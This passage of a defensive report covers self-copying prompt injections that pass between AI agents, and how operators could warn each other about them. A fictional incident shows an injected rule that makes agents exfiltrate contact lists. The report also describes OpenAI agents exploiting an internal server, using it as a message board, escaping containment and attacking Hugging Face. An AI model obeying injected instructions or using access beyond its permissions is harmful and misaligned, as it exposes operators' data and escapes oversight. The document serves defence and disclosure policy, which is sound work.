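Zhang and colleagues recommend that harnesses run tools in a container unless the operator turns this off. One decision by OpenClaw's maintainers could then protect thousands of agents whose operators would never have changed the setting. If 80% of agents kept the container and it blocked every infection, an attack would need an R₀ above 5 to keep growing.

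The 80% figure is an assumption. The survey suggests that operators leave default settings alone, but the defaults it covered were convenient. Some people would turn off a container that kept their agent from saving changes to its own rules. Agents on old versions or other harnesses would get no protection, and maintainers who compete for users have a reason to prefer convenient defaults.

Conditions for joining a forum give operators a direct reason to accept some inconvenience. If a forum admitted only agents that ran in containers, the driver would pay the €5 for access. But the forum can't check the settings on the driver's computer, and Moltbook could not even tell an agent from a script. A forum could instead send each newcomer a harmless request to save and repeat a code, and exclude agents that comply. An operator could still pass the test with one configuration and switch to another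 afterwards. A strict forum may also lose members to a more permissive one, which limits how strict any one platform can be.

Liability would make operators pay for the infections their agents cause. If the driver had to pay for other operators' expected losses, the container would save €6 instead of €2, enough to justify its cost. But a court would have to establish whose agent infected whose, which may require logs from several operators in different countries, and an operator with little money couldn't compensate hundreds of victims. Holding maintainers liable for unsafe defaults may be more practical than holding operators liable for each infection, because it would be easier to prove which settings a harness had when it was released. However, if volunteers who maintain free software were also liable, some of them might stop releasing it.

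## How could operators warn each other about a spreading exploit?

On 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It reached 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then online, according to a rough but widely repeated estimate. Programmers at several universities soon found ways to stop it, but many administrators had disconnected their machines as a precaution and couldn't receive the emailed fixes. No organisation had the job of collecting reports and telling everyone else what to do. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA set one up at Carnegie Mellon University. It became known as the CERT Coordination Center, from "computer emergency response team".

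A driver whose assistant has caught a payload from the garage has much the same problem as those administrators. The driver can tell the garage but has no way to reach the other people the garage's agent has written to.

### What response teams, identifiers and sharing centres do

Suppose somebody finds a flaw in the garage's booking software. They can report it to an *emergency response team*, which works out who is at risk and publishes advice. Most countries now have a national team. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does this work.

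A *vulnerability identifier* is a number for one flaw in one product. The most widely used list, CVE, began in 1999. If the finder, the software's maker and a scanning company all use the same number, the garage can tell that their three warnings are about one flaw.

Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a patch before the public hears about the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes after 45 days, with or without a patch. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, normally allows 90 days.

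*Sector sharing centres* let banks, hospitals or power companies pass signs of an attack to others in their industry, often without naming the victim. A bank can then block an address that was used to attack another bank that morning.

### What carries over to agents

Some agent incidents involve ordinary flaws that this system handles well. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, they exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the package server that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI notified Artifactory's maker, JFrog, which could then fix the flaw for all its customers. But the agents also acted on each other's messages, which JFrog could not prevent with an update.

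Fixing an exploit is also straightforward when one company runs the whole service. On 16 December 2025, OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent, the attack that could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. Nobody had to install anything, whereas a fix to OpenClaw protects only operators who update.

Many injected instructions leave nothing to patch, because the model processed the text as models normally do. *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* (Antipov, 2026) cites a test of 11 popular agents in which malicious instructions in ordinary project files worked on ten, at least in some scenarios. Giving each of the ten products its own CVE number would hide their shared weakness. It can also be unclear who is at fault, for example when the harm comes from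 how two products work together. Each maker can reasonably reply that its own product behaved as designed, as ServiceNow did when its agents recruited each other.

A further problem with identifiers is that a payload can change its wording at every hop. MITRE, the American non-profit that started the CVE list, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS has an identifier for self-copying prompts, AML.T0061, and PromptRiskDB, which republishes the entry, gives Morris II as a case study. But this number identifies a method, so two operators who both report it may have met the same payload or two unrelated ones. They would also need a number for the outbreak, based on features that survive rewording, such as the address infected agents send data to.

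A security bulletin that prints an attack's payload could expose AI agents to it, because many operators have agents that read the news for them. This risk is new, since printing a virus's code in a bulletin doesn't infect its readers.

### What a useful report contains

Responders can fail to stop an exploit if they aren't told how it spreads. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the package server as a message board. The leaders who handled a security incident on the same server in early July did not know how significant this was. They removed exposed passwords and had the server rebuilt, which happened to wipe the message board. By 8 July, agents had created a new one. The leaders missed the significance even though the team that saw the message board worked at the same company, so a warning between companies needs to state explicitly what the sender saw.

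A good report would list the affected model, harness and version, since a payload may depend on any of them. It would describe how the payload reached the agent and where the agent stored it. It would also separate what operators know about further spread from what they only suspect.

Dates matter in a warning because an agent can act on text long after reading it. Tran mentions injections on Moltbook that agents stored and that took effect only later, which makes the cause hard to trace. An operator who checks only the last day's messages could miss the source.

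Other operators also need a safe way to recognise the payload. A digital fingerprint of the exact text reveals nothing about its content, but it stops matching if a single word changes. Fingerprints would still catch payloads that agents copy exactly, as agents did with some payloads in *Mind Viruses*. Details the attack can't easily change, such as a web address or the name of a skill, are better clues. Behaviour can also be a clue, such as an agent editing its own instruction file shortly after talking to a stranger.

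A coordinator could instead train a detector on the known variants and let operators send it suspicious text. But operators would have to trust the coordinator with private messages, and an attacker could use the detector to find wording that gets past it. Limiting queries per operator would slow the attacker's search.

### One fictional incident, three operators

On Monday, an attacker alters a brake manufacturer's catalogue page. The parts supplier's agent reads the page and saves a new rule in its instruction file. The rule tells the agent to attach a certain note to every quote and to send its contact list to an outside address. The supplier's model attaches the note but does not send the contact list.

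On Tuesday, the garage's agent receives a quote, rewords the note and saves it in its memory. It also leaves the contacts alone. On Wednesday, the driver's assistant reads the garage's version and sends the contacts. That evening, the driver finds the email in the sent folder.

The driver complains to the garage. The garage searches its agent's files for the text the driver received and finds nothing, because the agent had stored different wording. The supplier, whose agent exchanges messages with 100 garages, has seen no harm.

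If the driver and the garage both report to a coordinator, it can match the outside address in the driver's sent folder with the one in the garage agent's memory. The garage's records show that the quote came from the supplier. The coordinator could then send the following report.

| Item | Entry | What another operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected systems | Supplier: model A, harness X 2.1. Garage: model B, harness Y 5.0. Driver: model C, harness X 2.0 | See that changing models is not enough |
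| Entry route | Altered catalogue page, then notes attached to quotes | Hold quotes with notes for a person to read |
| Storage | Instruction file on harness X, memory on harness Y | Look in the right place |
| Onward hops | Supplier to garage, confirmed in both agents' files. Garage to driver, confirmed in both | Judge how strong the evidence is |
| Dates | First known infection on Monday | Search far enough back |
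| Signs | Any saved rule about adding notes to quotes, or any message to the outside address | Find reworded copies without seeing the payload |
| Containment | Disconnect the agent, copy its files as evidence, restore them from before Monday, change its passwords, tell recent contacts | Clean the agent without destroying the trail |

The supplier has to disconnect its agent first, because otherwise that agent could reinfect the garages' agents as the garages clean them. Suppose 20 agents are infected on Wednesday evening and the number doubles daily. A warning that stops the spread on Thursday evening leaves 40 infected agents to clean, compared with 320 if the spread stops on Sunday evening.

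### How long a warning can wait

If infections double every *T* days, a delay of *d* days multiplies them by

2^(d/T).

A three-day delay therefore means eight times as many infections if they double daily, but only about a third more if they double weekly. The table applies the formula to the deadlines in the policy that OpenAI announced on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Including weekends, these are at least eight and sixteen calendar days.

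| Delay | Infections doubling daily | Infections doubling weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | × 8 | × 1.3 |
| 8 days | × 256 | × 2.2 |
| 16 days | × 65,536 | × 4.9 |

Growth would slow before infections reached the largest of these numbers, as the attack ran out of agents to infect. Growth may also be steady rather than exponential, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, in which case a three-day delay adds only three days' worth of new infections. But nobody knows at the start of an outbreak which pattern it will follow.

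OpenAI designed its framework to inform the public about misbehaving models, and it would be a poor way to warn other operators quickly. It sets no fixed deadline for complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify outsiders. The attack on Hugging Face would have been one of these cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The incidents that other operators most need to hear about therefore have no time limit. OpenAI does notify affected outsiders separately. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, quotes its criteria, which give priority to cases where its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed an outside site. By the time of that post, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations. An operator whose agent had picked up a payload with no visible harm might not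 qualify.

The operator under attack may also find out before the operator whose agents are responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents and five days before OpenAI said so publicly. So a warning system has to accept reports from operators who don't know where an attack came from.

OpenAI had seen self-copying injections only in simulations, and nobody was known to be using them. Cross dates OpenAI's discovery to 27 June 2026, and OpenAI published it on 25 September, 90 days later. The wait caused no known infections and gave OpenAI time to start training its models against the attack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the purpose of its attacking model as finding vulnerabilities "so we can fix them before wider deployment". Those fixes help people who will use OpenAI's next model, but not operators whose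 agents run on an older model or another company's.

Keeping the general idea secret protected little, because Morris II had been public since 2024 and Joos had described the self-copying attack on Copilot on 1 August. OpenAI could have announced in early July that assistants may copy hidden instructions into their replies, and advised operators to stop assistants from quoting incoming emails in full. The exact wording of OpenAI's injections was more worth protecting. OpenAI could have shared it only with other model developers, so that they could test their own models.

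When Håkon Måløy published the Copilot attack, he withheld the payload but explained that it was in tiny white text on a white background, which Copilot reads because it discards colour and font size. A firm can search its documents for tiny white text without seeing the payload. Måløy waited 144 days for a fix, far longer than the usual deadline of 45 or 90 days. Such a deadline makes sense while a patch is on its way and nobody is exploiting the flaw. Once an attack is spreading, or if no patch is likely, operators are better off with an early warning that describes what to look for.

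### Where an operator can report in late 2026

Several organisations and laws cover part of this work. In October 2024, MITRE opened an AI incident-sharing service that accepts reports from any organisation and passes anonymised accounts to its members. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI information-sharing centre (AI-ISAC) for critical infrastructure such as banking and energy.

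The US government has also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI. It checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Qualifying reports then go to VINCE, the system CISA uses for coordinated disclosure, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains. VINCE comes from the same Carnegie Mellon institute as the CERT Coordination Center, so the 1988 model is still in use. Gold Eagle could handle a flaw in how a harness loads its instruction file, but it would be a poor fit for a reworded payload that exploits no particular product.

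Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a payload that is spreading but has not yet caused such harm would not count. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but a garage's booking agent would not normally be one.

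California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Both laws apply to developers of frontier models and concern severe risks, so neither requires the garage to report.

| Channel | Would it cover an exploit that crosses operators? | Would a warning reach a small operator? |
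|---|---|---|
| MITRE's incident sharing | Yes, if somebody submits it | Not directly, unless the operator is a member |
| Frontier Model Forum | Yes, if a member learns of it | Only through a member's products |
| Proposed AI-ISAC | Probably, if it threatens critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| Gold Eagle and VINCE | Only the part that is a software flaw | Yes, through a patch or public notice |
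| OpenAI's framework | Only if OpenAI's models misbehave | Yes, if OpenAI publishes and the operator reads it |
| National response teams | Yes, in principle | Yes, if the operator follows their advisories |
| EU AI Act | Only after serious harm | No, reports go to the authorities |
| California and New York laws | Only if it meets a high threshold | No, reports go to the state |

National response teams come closest to covering both, but they would have to treat malicious text as seriously as malicious code. In the United States, CISA's role is unsettled. It is missing from the White House's AI task force, which experts say could hamper its work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). A bill that House Democrats reintroduced on 8 October would create a separate task force within CISA, but the agency would have a year after enactment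 to set it up (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*). Another proposal would make AI itself a critical infrastructure sector with CISA in charge, giving the industry access to federal services and tools (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). This would help companies that build models more than businesses, such as a garage, that rent them.

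OpenAI says that the industry has no common standard for disclosing misalignment. It hopes its framework will be a first step and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company has admitted its earlier disclosures were ad hoc and less frequent than they should have been. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about its agents' activity on the wiki. Two days after that article, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI to demand a list, by 24 September, of every incident in which its agents had escaped containment (Blumenthal, 2026).

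Small operators will probably never join a sharing centre, so a warning has to reach them through software they already use. A coordinator could contact a few dozen harness maintainers, marketplaces and platforms, and a harness such as OpenClaw could then show a notice the next time each agent starts. This would work even when nobody knows who owns an agent's account, as is the case for many accounts on forums like Moltbook. The warning would not reach agents whose harness never checks for notices.

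### Reasons to stay silent

A garage that reports an infection may give the driver evidence for a lawsuit. If courts made operators pay for the infections their agents cause, the garage would have even more reason to keep quiet. American pilots have less reason to keep quiet, because they can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator if they promptly report an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA. A similar rule for agents could protect operators who report within a day or two, while still letting victims sue using other evidence, such as logs.

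A 2015 US law that protects companies when they monitor their networks for attacks and share information about them is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 12 November, Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for reporting AI incidents and ways for infrastructure companies to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* advises companies to consider, before joining Gold Eagle, how it will handle liability and confidentiality.

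Confidentiality is an easier problem to solve than liability. An agent's logs may contain customers' emails, but the fictional report above contains none. The coordinator needs the operators' names to trace the hops, but can leave them out of what it publishes.

Companies worry about competition law because regulators are suspicious when rivals exchange information. American competition authorities said in 2014 that sharing technical details about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law if the sharing was properly designed. A joint decision to block every agent on a rival's harness would be riskier, since it could look like a boycott. The coordinator can avoid that risk by publishing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself whom to block.

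False alarms are a more serious problem. If 10,000 operators each spend 15 minutes on a false warning, they lose 2,500 hours, and many will ignore the next one. A dishonest competitor could also falsely report the parts supplier and get 100 garages to cut it off. Before naming an operator, the coordinator should require either evidence from an agent's files or reports from at least two operators it knows to be separate, since one person can run dozens of accounts. It can still send an unconfirmed warning if it requests only steps that are easy to take and to reverse, such as holding notes attached to quotes for a day.

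Warnings can also help attackers. An attacker who learns that operators are looking for a certain address will move to another. But agents already infected keep using the old address unless the payload can fetch a new one, so the attacker may lose control of many of them by moving. Attackers could also send fake warnings that tell agents to replace their instruction files with a "clean" version. To guard against this, the coordinator should sign its warnings and address them to people, and a harness should never let an agent carry out a warning's instructions without its operator's approval.
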